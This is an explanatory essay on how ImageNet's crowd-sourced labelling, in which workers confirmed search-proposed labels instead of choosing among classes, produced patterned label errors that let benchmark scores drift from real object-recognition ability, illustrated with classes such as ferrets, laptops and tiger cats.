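# How crowd-sourced labelling can pull a benchmark such as ImageNet away from the task it stands for

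## How ImageNet was built and how models are scored on it

ImageNet is a database of photographs sorted by the kind of object they show. A group at Princeton University presented it in 2009, and since 2010 researchers have used a subset covering 1,000 classes of object to compare image classifiers. An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and outputs the name of a class, such as "whippet" or "container ship". Each photograph has one recorded label, and a classifier's score is, roughly, how often its answer matches that label.

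ImageNet is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with recorded answers and a scoring rule, used to compare models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark of this type into four parts: a learning problem (what the model must predict), data split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The ability that a benchmark stands for is its task, which for ImageNet is recognising the objects in photographs. ImageNet's own photographs are already labelled, so people care about a model's score as evidence of how well it would recognise objects in other photographs. How good that evidence is depends a great deal on where the images and labels came from.

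ImageNet became famous in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million parameters (numbers that training adjusts), won that year's ImageNet challenge by about 11 percentage points. The contest's organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, call this a turning point for large-scale object recognition in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% by 2015. The last annual contest took place in 2017, but Freiesleben and Zezulka, in a paper revised in August 2026, still used ImageNet as their case study for how a field can tell whether it is making progress.

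### Classes from a dictionary

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English that groups synonyms into "synsets". "Is a" links arrange the synsets in a tree, in which a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, a dog is a canine, and so on up to mammal. Using WordNet saved the builders some work because it already groups different words for the same thing and separates different meanings of the same word, such as "bank" for the side of a river and "bank" for the place that holds money.

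In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to find 500 to 1,000 clean images for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets. They had 3.2 million images in 5,247 synsets when they published, and by August 2014 the database held about 14.2 million images in 21,841 synsets. About a fifth of the synsets in the 2009 version had very few images, either because there were few on the web or because the concept is hard to photograph, as with "two-year-old horse".

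The challenge needed a shorter, fixed list of classes. For the first contest, in 2010, Russakovsky and colleagues drew synsets at random from those then available and removed the obscure ones by hand. They also required that no class be an ancestor of another in the tree, so the list cannot include both "dog" and "whippet". A single photograph can still contain objects from two different classes. In 2011 they changed 321 classes because a new part of the contest required programs to draw a box around the object, and classes such as "New Zealand beach" have no clear boundaries. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. The list then stayed the same, with 120 dog breeds, or about one class in eight.

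### From a search query to a proposed label

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a whippet on a lawn with a tennis ball between its paws. The steps it goes through here are the ones ImageNet's builders describe.

Deng and colleagues searched for pictures of each class by sending the words of its synset to several image search engines. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so they added more queries. When a word from a parent synset also appeared in WordNet's definition of the class, they ran another search with that word added. WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so they searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". They also translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using the WordNets for those languages.

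After removing duplicates within each class, ImageNet's creators had more than 10,000 candidate images per class on average. They needed that many because, by an estimate they cite, only about 10% of image search results at the time showed what the searcher had asked for. At that rate, 10,000 candidates would yield around 1,000 usable images, the top of their target range.

A search for "whippet dog" returns the photograph on the lawn. Because that query found it, the photograph can enter the dataset only as "whippet". In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) call the class whose search query retrieved an image its "proposed label". At this stage, no person working on the dataset has looked at the picture.

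### The vote

In the next step, people checked the candidate images through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where anyone could post small jobs and pay others to do them. (Amazon closed it permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).) Workers saw the definition of one class, with a link to Wikipedia, and a grid of images, and were asked to mark every image that contained an object of that class. They did not see the names of the other classes, so they were checking a label rather than choosing one.

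The instructions encouraged labellers to accept an image even if the object was partly hidden, there were several objects, or the scene was cluttered. The tennis ball in the photograph of the whippet is therefore no reason to reject the image. Deng and colleagues wanted objects in varied positions and poses against varied backgrounds. To measure this variety, they averaged the images in a class into one picture and looked at the size of the compressed file. The average of a varied class is a grey blur, which compresses to a smaller file than the visible shape left by similar images. By this measure, ImageNet was more varied than Caltech101, an older dataset, on the four animals they compared.

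Workers make mistakes, and they disagree more about some classes than others. When six of them looked at three photographs and answered whether each showed a Burmese cat, all six said yes to one photograph, and they split four to two and three to three on the others. The builders therefore let the number of votes vary by class. For each class they first took a random sample of the candidates and had at least 10 workers vote on every image in it. From those votes they worked out how likely an image was to be a good one, given any smaller combination of yes and no votes. For the rest of the candidates they collected votes only until this confidence reached a preset threshold. The figures that Deng and colleagues print for two classes show how much the difficulty of the class matters:

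| Votes so far | Confidence for "cat" | Confidence for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

With an illustrative threshold of 0.90, two yes votes would be enough to accept an image as a cat, but accepting one as a Burmese cat would take three. In either category, an image with two yes votes and one no would need more votes.

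The "good" images behind these confidences are presumably the ones that most of the first ten or more voters accepted, since Deng and colleagues mention no expert at this stage and list expert annotation of difficult classes as future work. If so, 0.90 is the probability that a larger crowd would agree with the three people who have voted, which is a weaker claim than a 0.90 probability that the cat is Burmese.

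Later accounts disagree about how many votes each image received. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that at least 10 workers labelled every image. In the 2009 paper by ImageNet's builders, however, that minimum applies only to the initial sample, and an easy image outside it could be accepted with far fewer votes. Tsipras and colleagues are closer to the 2009 paper. They write that the number of votes was adaptive and that a small pool of annotators helped set the thresholds for each class. The builders' description is the better authority, and it gives no single number of votes per image. Anyone who assumes ten will overestimate how much an ordinary ImageNet label was checked.

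Whippets are probably more like Burmese cats than like cats in general in this respect, so suppose the photograph on the lawn gets three yes votes and passes. Its record now contains the label "whippet" but not the ball, even though "tennis ball" is also one of the 1,000 classes.

Deng and colleagues had a separate group of people check images from 80 synsets sampled at each depth of the mammal and vehicle trees. They reported an average precision of 99.7%, where precision is the share of images under a label that belong there. Russakovsky and colleagues then checked 1,500 images from the challenge's test set themselves and found five errors, which also gives 99.7%. Both checks started from the recorded label, so neither could identify other objects in an image, such as a tennis ball, that the label left out. Later teams that annotated the images again using other procedures found much more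 to correct.

### Training, validation and test images

For the challenge, the organisers took their training images straight from ImageNet. They collected further images by the same procedure and divided these at random into a validation set and a test set. Since 2012 the sizes have been as follows:

| Set | Images | Images per class | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 | Models learn from these images and labels |
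| Validation | 50,000 | 50 | Developers check their models on these; the labels are public |
| Test | 100,000 | 100 | The organisers score contest entries on these; the labels are hidden |

Contestants ran their models on unlabelled test images and sent the predictions to a server, which compared them with the hidden labels. This is inconvenient outside the contest, so researchers test on the 50,000 validation images instead. An "ImageNet score" in a paper is nearly always a score on those images.

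The images in the training, validation and test sets were all collected with the same search queries and selected by the same kind of vote among crowd workers. A model can therefore learn any biases in this procedure from the training images and use them to score higher on the validation images.

### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

The organisers knew that one label per image was a compromise, but labelling every class in every image would have taken too much work. Russakovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a sister contest, in which programs had to find every object belonging to any of 200 classes. Asking people about each class separately for 60,000 images would have taken 80 times as much work as labelling one object in each of 150,000 images. The organisers reduced the work for that contest by arranging the questions in a tree, so that if someone answered no to "is there an animal in the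 image?", they didn't need to ask about each kind of animal. They did not do the same for the 1,000 classes of the main benchmark.

Their own example of the trouble this causes is a photograph of a strawberry and an apple whose recorded label is "strawberry". A model that sees both fruits has no way of knowing which one to name. So they let each model give up to five answers per image and counted the image as correct if any of the five matched. In symbols, if image *i* has the recorded label *C<sub>i</sub>* and the model answers *c<sub>i1</sub>* to *c<sub>i5</sub>*, then

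$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} d(c_{ij}, C_i)$$

where *N* is the number of images and *d* is 0 if the answer equals the label and 1 if it does not. The minimum over *j* picks out the best of the five answers, so one hit is enough. Top-5 accuracy is one minus this error. Top-1 accuracy is stricter: it is the share of images on which the model's first answer, the one it is most confident in, equals the recorded label.

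For the photograph on the lawn, a model that answers "tennis ball" first and "whippet" second is wrong by the top-1 rule and right by the top-5 rule. So is a model that answers "Italian greyhound", a smaller breed with its own class, first and "whippet" second. Both models get the same score under either rule, although the first model's top answer is something in the picture and the second's is the wrong breed.

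Top-5 accuracy can give a model full marks even when four of its five answers are nonsense. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model that answers with that breed, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan is scored as correct. A model that answers with two other schnauzer breeds, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is scored as wrong, even if the photograph shows a dog sitting in a street and all five guesses are reasonable.

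The organisers also tried a third measure, which penalised a mistake more the further apart the two classes lie in the WordNet tree, so that confusing two breeds of dog would count for less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so the organisers dropped this one and top-1, and from 2012 ranked by top-5 alone. That is a good reason for a contest, which only has to find a winner, but it doesn't show which of the three, if any, accurately measures how well the winner recognises objects.

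## What it means for a benchmark to be misaligned with its task

ImageNet has a class for the black-footed ferret, a wild North American species. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, had an expert check the 50 validation images with that label. Only one shows a black-footed ferret, and about 40 show domestic ferrets, for which ImageNet has no class. A model that labels every domestic ferret "black-footed ferret" is marked correct on about 40 of these images, while a model that uses the label only for the wild species is marked correct on one.

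This is an example of benchmark-task misalignment, a term that comes from Tsipras and colleagues. It means a systematic difference between what raises the score on a benchmark and what improves performance on the task. To make this more exact, take the task to be naming something that is really in the photograph. Let *S* be a model's top-1 accuracy on the recorded labels, and *A* the share of images on which its first answer is really correct. Then

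$$S = A + U - M$$

where *U* is the share of images on which the model matches a recorded label that is wrong (unearned credit), and *M* is the share on which it gives a correct answer that is not the recorded label (missed credit). Answering "tennis ball" for the photograph labelled "whippet" adds to *M*. Answering "black-footed ferret" for a pet adds to *U*.

A benchmark becomes misaligned when a model can raise *U* or lower *M* without raising *A*. Mistakes in the labels aren't enough on their own. Suppose each image shows only one object and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. No model can predict a random label, so *U* is close to zero, *M* is about a tenth of *A*, and *S* is about 0.9 × *A*. Every model loses about a tenth of its score, so the better recogniser still scores higher.

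### Four other reasons a score can mislead

**Sampling error** is the variation in a model's score that comes from which images happen to be in the test set. A model that is right 85% of the time has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points on 50,000 images, so a lead of 0.1 points over another model may be due to chance. The error is much larger on smaller tests. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a 2017 contest to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, in which the winning model for school grades changed in more than half of the cases when researchers resampled the test set. More test data reduces sampling error, but it would not fix the problem with the ferrets, because another 5,000 images from the same searches and the same kind of vote would presumably contain thousands of pets.

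**Repeated tuning to one test set** lets lucky gains in score accumulate. If a team trained 100 equally good versions of a model and published the one that scored highest on the validation set, that version would beat the average by about 0.4 points through luck alone, assuming the versions made their mistakes independently. Researchers had reason to worry about this because they had already reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 images when *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* appeared in 2019.

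Researchers have found little overfitting from repeated use of the same test sets. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that when another team built a new ImageNet test set by following the original steps, the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, even though newer models had had more time to adapt to the old images. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a similar result for about a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions. These results are reassuring about tuning, but we can learn little from them about misalignment, because a new test set built the same way would repeat the original's mistakes, and a model that had learned those mistakes would keep its advantage.

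**Leakage** means that test images are also in the training data. It usually inflates scores, because the model can memorise the answers. But Kisel and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that 797 ImageNet validation images also appear in the training set under different labels, so a model that memorises them gets them wrong. When they removed these images, the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a classifier from 2021, rose from 85.56% to 86.51%. Removing the shared images fixes leakage but not the problem with the ferrets.

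A sound benchmark score can be irrelevant when a model is used on images unlike the test images. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) cites a count in which 45% of the images in the 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India. A shop in Delhi that runs an ImageNet classifier on photographs of its stock may therefore get poor results even if every label in ImageNet is right. The thin coverage of countries such as India is a fault in the benchmark if ImageNet is claimed to represent objects anywhere in the world. If the claim is only about photographs like ImageNet's, the shop has used the model outside its range.

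### From a score to a claim about the task

Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a way to see where each of these problems does its damage. They borrow it from psychological testing, where researchers ask what a test score entitles them to conclude. On this view, a benchmark is not valid or invalid in itself. Validity belongs to a particular conclusion, which follows from the scores only together with some further assumptions. For the claim that a good ImageNet score means a model is good at classifying images, Freiesleben and Zezulka separate three steps:

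| Step | What it claims | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would do as well on new items of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model; the items are independent draws from one distribution; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems and data; scores under one metric are informative about scores under others |
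| Conceptualization | It would do as well on the task itself | The learning problem describes the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects success at the task |

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and weaker conditions are enough for weaker conclusions. For example, a claim about which of two models is better needs less support than a claim about how accurate either one is.

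Generalization is a statistical matter. The benchmark gives the error on a finite set of images, and the aim is to estimate the expected error,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

where *f* is the model, *X* an image, *Y* its label, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Sampling error, tuning and leakage all interfere with this estimate. But *Y* here is whatever label the dataset's procedure would record. If the procedure labels pet ferrets as black-footed ferrets, then *R* is the rate at which the model disagrees with that procedure, and a perfect estimate of *R* is still a perfect estimate of the wrong thing.

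The shop in Delhi runs into difficulty with extrapolation. Agreement with other benchmarks is good evidence that extrapolation is sound, as long as they don't share ImageNet's faults. A dataset with the same classes and the same labelling method could agree with ImageNet because both reward the same mistakes.

Misalignment mostly breaks the conceptualization step. If 49 of the 50 images in an animal's class show something else, the images do not represent that animal, and counting matches with their label does not measure success at recognising it. Similarly, Kisel and colleagues found that every validation image in the "canoe" class shows a kayak, so a model's score on that class is no evidence of how well it recognises canoes.

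### The argument in four premises

The case that crowd-sourced labelling pulled ImageNet away from its task goes like this:

1. The workers checked a proposed label. They did not choose one.
2. So the errors in the labels follow patterns.
3. Models learn those patterns.
4. So part of a gain in score need not be a gain on the task.

Each of these could turn out to be false, and it helps to know what would show it.

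Workers only checked proposed labels. According to ImageNet's builders, they didn't see the other class names and couldn't move an image to a better class. The dataset also shows signs of this procedure. Kisel and colleagues found 29 pairs of identical photographs in the validation set, with different labels on the two copies in each pair. Both labels may be acceptable if the photograph shows two objects, but the procedure never required anyone to choose between them.

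Pet ferrets make up about 80% of the images in ImageNet's "black-footed ferret" class, 40% of those in "polecat" and 10% of those in "weasel". If the errors had no pattern, pet ferrets would be just as likely to turn up under "container ship". The pattern arises because WordNet gives "ferret" as a synonym for the black-footed ferret, and ImageNet's builders used synonyms as search queries. A search for "ferret" finds pets, and a worker who sees a pet next to that definition has little reason to object. Kisel and colleagues chose these classes to illustrate how hard labelling can be, so the figures show that patterned errors exist, but not how common they are in other classes.

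The claim that models learn the patterns is harder to test. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, used trained annotators to relabel the whole validation set. The new annotation contradicts the recorded label on 4,150 of the 48,114 images that contain something from the 1,000 classes. EVA-02, a 2024 classifier and the most accurate one they tested, matches the recorded label on about 43,940 images. It gives a correct answer on about 42,570 of the images where the recorded label is right. At least 1,370 or so of its matches must therefore be with wrong labels, so EVA-02 reproduces at least a third of the 4,150.

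That is far above chance, but it doesn't prove that EVA-02 learned the errors from ImageNet. Some of these animals and objects look alike, and a model could confuse them for the same reasons that people do. The premise would be refuted if a model of similar ability that had never trained on ImageNet's labels matched the wrong ones just as often. The closest comparison supports the premise. Correcting the labels raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model (one that takes images as well as text), by 5.1 points and EVA-02's by 0.05. Volkov and colleagues conclude that models which rely less on supervised training are more sensitive to label quality. The comparison isn't clean, though, because GPT-5.4 is also a much weaker classifier on this test and some of its gain comes from images with several correct answers.

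There is also evidence that models don't learn many of the errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels and looked at the images that all of them got wrong. Of the 1,833 such images with a clear verdict from the new annotation, 61% had a wrong label. None of the 66 models reproduced these wrong labels, which number about 1,100 and make up roughly a fifth of all the wrong labels in the validation set. The premise should therefore say that models learn some of the patterns.

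The last step would fail if gains on the recorded labels matched gains on corrected labels, across many pairs of models. Here is one pair that doesn't match, from Volkov and colleagues' figures:

| Model | Recorded labels (*S*) | Corrected labels (*A*) | Difference (*U* − *M*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EffNet-L2 (older) | 89.82% | 90.52% | −0.70 |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | −0.05 |
| Gain | 1.51 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

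EVA-02 is the better model with both the original and the corrected labels. But 0.65 points of its 1.51-point lead, just over 40%, come from matching more wrong labels, guessing better which of several correct labels ImageNet recorded, or both. This comparison covers only one pair of models and one set of corrections, which may contain errors of its own. It shows that a gain in score can overstate the gain on the task, but not by how much it usually does.

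### Is "object recognition" too vague?

Calling ImageNet misaligned assumes that it has a definite task, which Raji and colleagues give reasons to doubt. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues think that benchmarks of "general" ability have the same flaw, because any dataset is finite and reflects its makers' choices. Even a larger dataset could not measure object recognition in general.

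ImageNet's builders said in 2009 that it had the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of "the image world", but they took its classes from a dictionary, not from any theory of what seeing involves. Raji and colleagues cite "New Zealand beach", a class the organisers later dropped, as an example of how arbitrary the list is. The many dog breeds are an equally good example.

If this is right, saying that ImageNet is misaligned with general object recognition is not very informative, because the same would be true of any possible benchmark. I think the objection succeeds against the general claim.

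The criticism does not apply to a narrower task. Raji and colleagues want benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, and *A* in the equation above comes close to this. It measures how often the model names a class that is present in a photograph containing something from these 1,000 classes. People can check this by looking at the photographs, and they don't need a theory of vision to see that a pet ferret is not a black-footed ferret.

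ImageNet has one class for "laptop" and another for "notebook computer", and WordNet's definitions of the two overlap, so for many photographs there is no way to decide which label is right. Guo compared two human relabellings of the whole validation set and found that they agree on whether ImageNet's label is right for only 86% of images. For the other 14%, whether a model's answer is marked correct depends on whose corrections are used.

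## Checking a proposed label and choosing the right one

The workers who checked photographs for ImageNet's "laptop" class saw its definition, "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap", but not the name of another class, "notebook computer". A notebook computer fits that definition, so they had good reason to accept photographs of one. The same problem arises between classes that really are different.

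One of ImageNet's dog breeds is the Lhasa apso, which WordNet defines as "a breed of terrier having a long heavy coat raised in Tibet as watchdogs". Suppose a search for this breed also returns a picture of a Tibetan terrier, another shaggy dog from Tibet, which has its own class. Someone choosing between the two names would look for differences between the breeds. A worker who sees only the Lhasa definition has to decide whether the dog is close enough to it, which depends on what the other classes are. Accepting a loose match would be reasonable if ImageNet had no other shaggy dogs, but it has 24 breeds of terrier alone, and the workers didn't know that. Tsipras and colleagues call the question of whether a picture matches a given label "somewhat leading", and say that it makes people prone to answer yes when the picture shows a similar class.

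Asking more people doesn't solve this. Imagine that the search for "Lhasa" returns 100 pictures, and that a worker says yes to 90% of the Lhasas, 80% of the Tibetan terriers and 2% of everything else. These numbers are invented, and they assume that workers vote independently. On average, the vote would go like this:

| | Search results | Accepted by one worker | Accepted by a majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
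| Lhasas | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Tibetan terriers | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Anything else | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Tibetan terriers as a share of the column | 20% | 26% | 28% |

The vote removes nearly all the unrelated pictures, but nine voters let through more Tibetan terriers than one voter does. A larger crowd shows more reliably what the typical worker thinks, and here the typical worker thinks a Tibetan terrier is a Lhasa. Volkov and colleagues say that majority votes in general reduce random errors but not the biases annotators share. ImageNet's adaptive vote would not have helped either, because the votes that set its thresholds came from the same kind of worker.

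When a search engine returns images of one class in a search for a similar one, the vote probably won't correct the mistake, so the labels for those classes are only about as accurate as the search results.

### Asking the same crowd both questions

Tsipras and colleagues tested how much the form of the question matters by asking Mechanical Turk workers both questions about the same images. They drew ten images at random from each class of the validation set, 10,000 in all.

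Nobody can choose sensibly from 1,000 labels at once, so the researchers first made a short list of plausible ones for each image. They took the top five predictions from each of ten classifiers, ranging from AlexNet (57% top-1 accuracy) to EfficientNet-B7 (85%), and added the ImageNet label if it was missing. Because the models' predictions overlapped, this gave about 14 potential labels per image.

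Next they repeated ImageNet's label-checking task, which they call CONTAINS, for every potential label. Each grid had 48 images, including at least five controls whose ImageNet label was already the one being checked. The researchers threw out about 10% of the completed grids because the worker had missed too many controls.

Nine workers saw each grid. An image's selection frequency for a class is the share of those workers who ticked it for that class. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced this measure and used it to help rebuild ImageNet's test set. If seven of the nine workers tick the whippet on the lawn when asked about Italian greyhounds, the photograph has a selection frequency of 0.78 for "Italian greyhound". It could also have 1.0 for both "whippet" and "tennis ball", since the task doesn't require workers to choose between labels.

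In the label-choosing task, CLASSIFY, a new set of workers saw each image with a short list of candidate labels. The list always included the ImageNet label, and normally every label that at least half of the earlier workers had ticked. It also included less popular labels that were far from the ImageNet label in WordNet, because those might name a second object. The researchers left out about 3,090 images on which the ImageNet label had more than twice the selection frequency of any other, and 150 on which nobody had ticked the ImageNet label, probably because it was simply wrong. That left 6,761 images.

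Nine workers looked at each of these. They marked every label that applied, choosing only one per object, and said which label named the main object. A worker who couldn't decide between two dog breeds had to guess.

Different people can give the same object different names, so the researchers then had to work out which labels belonged together. In their example, a photograph shows a terrier and a soccer ball. One worker marks "Scotch terrier" and "soccer ball", and another marks "toy terrier" and "soccer ball". Both workers see two objects, but together they use three labels. The researchers used a program that tried every grouping of the labels and picked the one that best separated labels the same worker had given to different objects. They then gave each object its most popular label and used majority votes to decide how many objects there were and which was the main one.

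### What the workers answered

In the label-checking task, workers ticked some other label at least as often as the ImageNet label on nearly 40% of the images. On more than 70%, they ticked another label at least half as often.

Accepting several labels for one image is sometimes harmless. More than a fifth of the images contain objects from several classes, and a worker who accepts both "whippet" and "tennis ball" for a photograph that shows both is correct. But workers also accepted as many as ten classes for images in which they saw only one object. Hardly any object belongs to ten of ImageNet's classes, so most of those answers must be wrong.

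When workers saw the candidate labels together, they settled on far fewer for the main object. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the confusion comes from the task as well as from the workers' lack of expertise, but this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The count includes only labels that at least two workers chose. Nine workers with one choice each can give two votes to at most four labels, while in the label-checking task all nine could say yes to all 14, so the count would have fallen even if seeing the alternatives had taught the workers nothing.

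A better comparison is how often the crowd's favourite was the ImageNet label. In the label-checking task, the ImageNet label was the clear favourite on a little over 60% of images. When workers chose from a list, their main label matched ImageNet's on about 80%. These figures aren't strictly comparable either, because a tie counts against ImageNet's label in the first, and workers have to pick one object out of several in the second. Even so, a gap of this size suggests that people can often tell similar classes apart once they know the alternatives.

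The other 20% is not ImageNet's error rate. In some of those images the workers thought a different object was the main one. In others they gave the same object a different name, and the workers may have been wrong. Within groups of similar classes, especially dog breeds, the workers disagreed with ImageNet's labels more than the classifiers did.

Tsipras and colleagues also warn that their selection frequencies for the ImageNet labels may be too low. A photograph got into ImageNet as a whippet only because an earlier crowd had accepted it as one. If just five of nine new workers agree, there is a good chance that the nine happened to be unusually strict. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the other labels, because they hadn't been through this filter. A second reason to suspect that 40% is too high is that each image has about 13 rival labels, and with only nine voters, one of them may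 tie with the ImageNet label by luck.

The researchers checked for the first problem by redoing the analysis with five workers per label instead of nine. Having fewer votes makes the frequencies noisier, which should worsen both problems, but the results barely changed. The label-choosing task avoids the first problem because ImageNet's builders never used that question to select images. The 40% figure may be imprecise, but it is unlikely to be badly wrong.

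### Pairs of classes that nobody could tell apart

For some pairs of classes, workers consistently accepted both names for images from either class. Classifiers could still tell some of these pairs apart, which is possible if the search engines had kept the two classes separate. A model can learn a distinction from well-sorted images even if the workers who checked them couldn't see it.

On other pairs of classes, even the best models that Tsipras and colleagues tested in 2020 were right less than 40% of the time. Most of their mistakes came from mistaking one class for the other, and no model could separate the two much better than chance. The searches had probably mixed up the pictures for these pairs and the workers had failed to sort them out, so the models had almost nothing from which to learn the difference.

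The pairs became ambiguous in different ways. An assault rifle is a rifle, so anyone asked whether a picture of one contains a rifle should say yes. That answer is correct, but it doesn't help decide whether the picture belongs in the "rifle" or "assault rifle" class.

Two other classes are called "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit". Kisel and colleagues point out that WordNet defines the first as tights for dancers or gymnasts and the second as a woman's one-piece bathing suit. A search for "maillot" can return either garment, and a worker who judges by the name will accept both. The Wikipedia links that workers saw for laptops and notebook computers also overlapped.

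Kisel and colleagues tried the laptop pair on OpenCLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures on the web instead of from ImageNet's labels. Its answers on ImageNet's training images were:

| ImageNet label | "Laptop" | "Notebook computer" | Another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 35.8% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| Notebook computer | 17.2% | 65.8% | 17.0% |

OpenCLIP agreed with ImageNet's labels on about 62% of the "laptop" and "notebook" images that it put in one of those two classes, when guessing would give 50%. It labelled more of ImageNet's "laptop" images as notebooks than as laptops.

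Some newer classifiers do better on such pairs, but this may not be progress. According to *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), more accurate models use biases in the labels to pick the "correct" one of two equivalent classes. Suppose ImageNet's "notebook" pictures come more often from shops and its "laptop" pictures from people's desks. A model that learns this will have higher top-1 accuracy because fewer of its correct answers are marked wrong, but it will be no better at recognising portable computers. Volkov and colleagues remove this advantage in their new annotation by counting either name as right.

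Other pairs of classes overlap only partly. WordNet defines a "tusker" as an animal with tusks, which according to the 2024 paper includes every African elephant and many Indian elephants. ImageNet has separate classes for all three. The organisers did not allow any class to be an ancestor of another in WordNet, but this rule did not prevent the overlap, because "tusker" and "African elephant" are on separate branches of the tree.

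### When the class name is the problem

The words in a search query can have meanings other than the one in the class definition. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) lists "sunglasses" and "sunglass" among the pairs of classes that are practically duplicates. Kisel and colleagues found that WordNet defines a sunglass as a convex lens for starting fires with the sun's rays, but the pictures in the class show ordinary sunglasses.

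Workers checking the label should have caught this mistake. The definition was on the screen, and they didn't need to know about any other class to see that sunglasses are not a lens for starting fires. Most workers presumably went by the name or the Wikipedia link and didn't read the definition closely.

The errors in the "tiger cat" class are harder to blame on careless workers. WordNet defines a tiger cat as "a cat having a striped coat". The class contains tigers, striped house cats, and small wild cats from South America, which people also call tiger cats. OpenCLIP labelled 23.8% of the training images in this class as tigers. It also recognised 99.2% of the images in ImageNet's separate "tiger" class, so most of those tiger labels are probably correct.

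Tigers were labelled "tiger cat" because annotators were asked only whether that label fit, not because they lacked expertise. A tiger is a cat in the broad sense, and it has a striped coat, so the label could seem right. Almost anyone can tell a tiger from a house cat, so few people would have chosen the wrong label if "tiger" had been next to "tiger cat" on the screen.

### What took an expert to see

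Other mistakes are hard to spot without specialist knowledge. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) checked all 13,450 validation images in the 269 wild animal classes, which make up 27% of ImageNet. They recruited 20 specialists, including two postdoctoral researchers and a zookeeper for the primates. Between one and three specialists looked at each image, depending on the group of animals.

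The specialists answered a question similar to the one put to ImageNet's workers. For each image, they answered yes, no or maybe to whether the label matched the animal in the picture. The majority decided, and a tie counted in favour of the label. They rejected 12.3% of the labels overall, with rates from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. In 16 of the classes, at least half of the images were mislabelled.

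This is good evidence that expertise itself matters. All these images had passed ImageNet's vote, and people who knew more about animals caught the mistakes when asked much the same question. The specialists also had the advantage of knowing the other classes. Luccioni and Rolnick had also asked them whether each class overlapped with another on the list.

For any particular mistake, we can ask whether ordinary workers would have avoided it if they had been choosing from a list. That depends on whether the right name was on the list. The first three columns below come from the audit, and the last compares its findings with ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

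| Class | Images that are wrong | What many of them show | Could a list of ImageNet's classes have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves, many of them ladybugs | Yes, for the ladybugs, which have a class |
| Crane (the bird) | 22% | Herons and egrets | Yes, for one species of egret, which has a class |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species | Perhaps: other foxes have classes, but "kit" also means a young fox |
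| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars | No, neither has a class |
| Goldfinch | 90% | American goldfinches, when the class is for a different species | No, the American goldfinch has no class |

Luccioni and Rolnick think that the annotators' inexperience was probably the biggest cause of the errors. They point out that inexperience could cause mistakes both when a photographer described the picture on the web and when a worker checked it. The error rates fit this explanation. In classes that cover a single species, which takes more knowledge to identify, 15.5% of images were wrongly labelled, compared with 9.2% in broader classes such as "scorpion".

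But the beetles show that inexperience can't be the whole explanation. Most people can recognise a ladybug if someone gives them the word. To answer the question they were given, ImageNet's workers had to know that "leaf beetle" means a family of beetles, not any beetle on a leaf. A list of labels would have made that knowledge unnecessary for many of the pictures.

A list of labels would have helped little with goldfinches and centipedes, however, unless it had also offered "none of these", and even then a worker would have to know that a millipede is not a centipede.

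Expertise also matters when the right name is on the list. A worker choosing between "Lhasa" and "Tibetan terrier" can tell that the two differ but may not know how. Volkov and colleagues cite Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), who found, using bird photographs, that one expert's label on such fine distinctions is better than the average of ten crowd labels.

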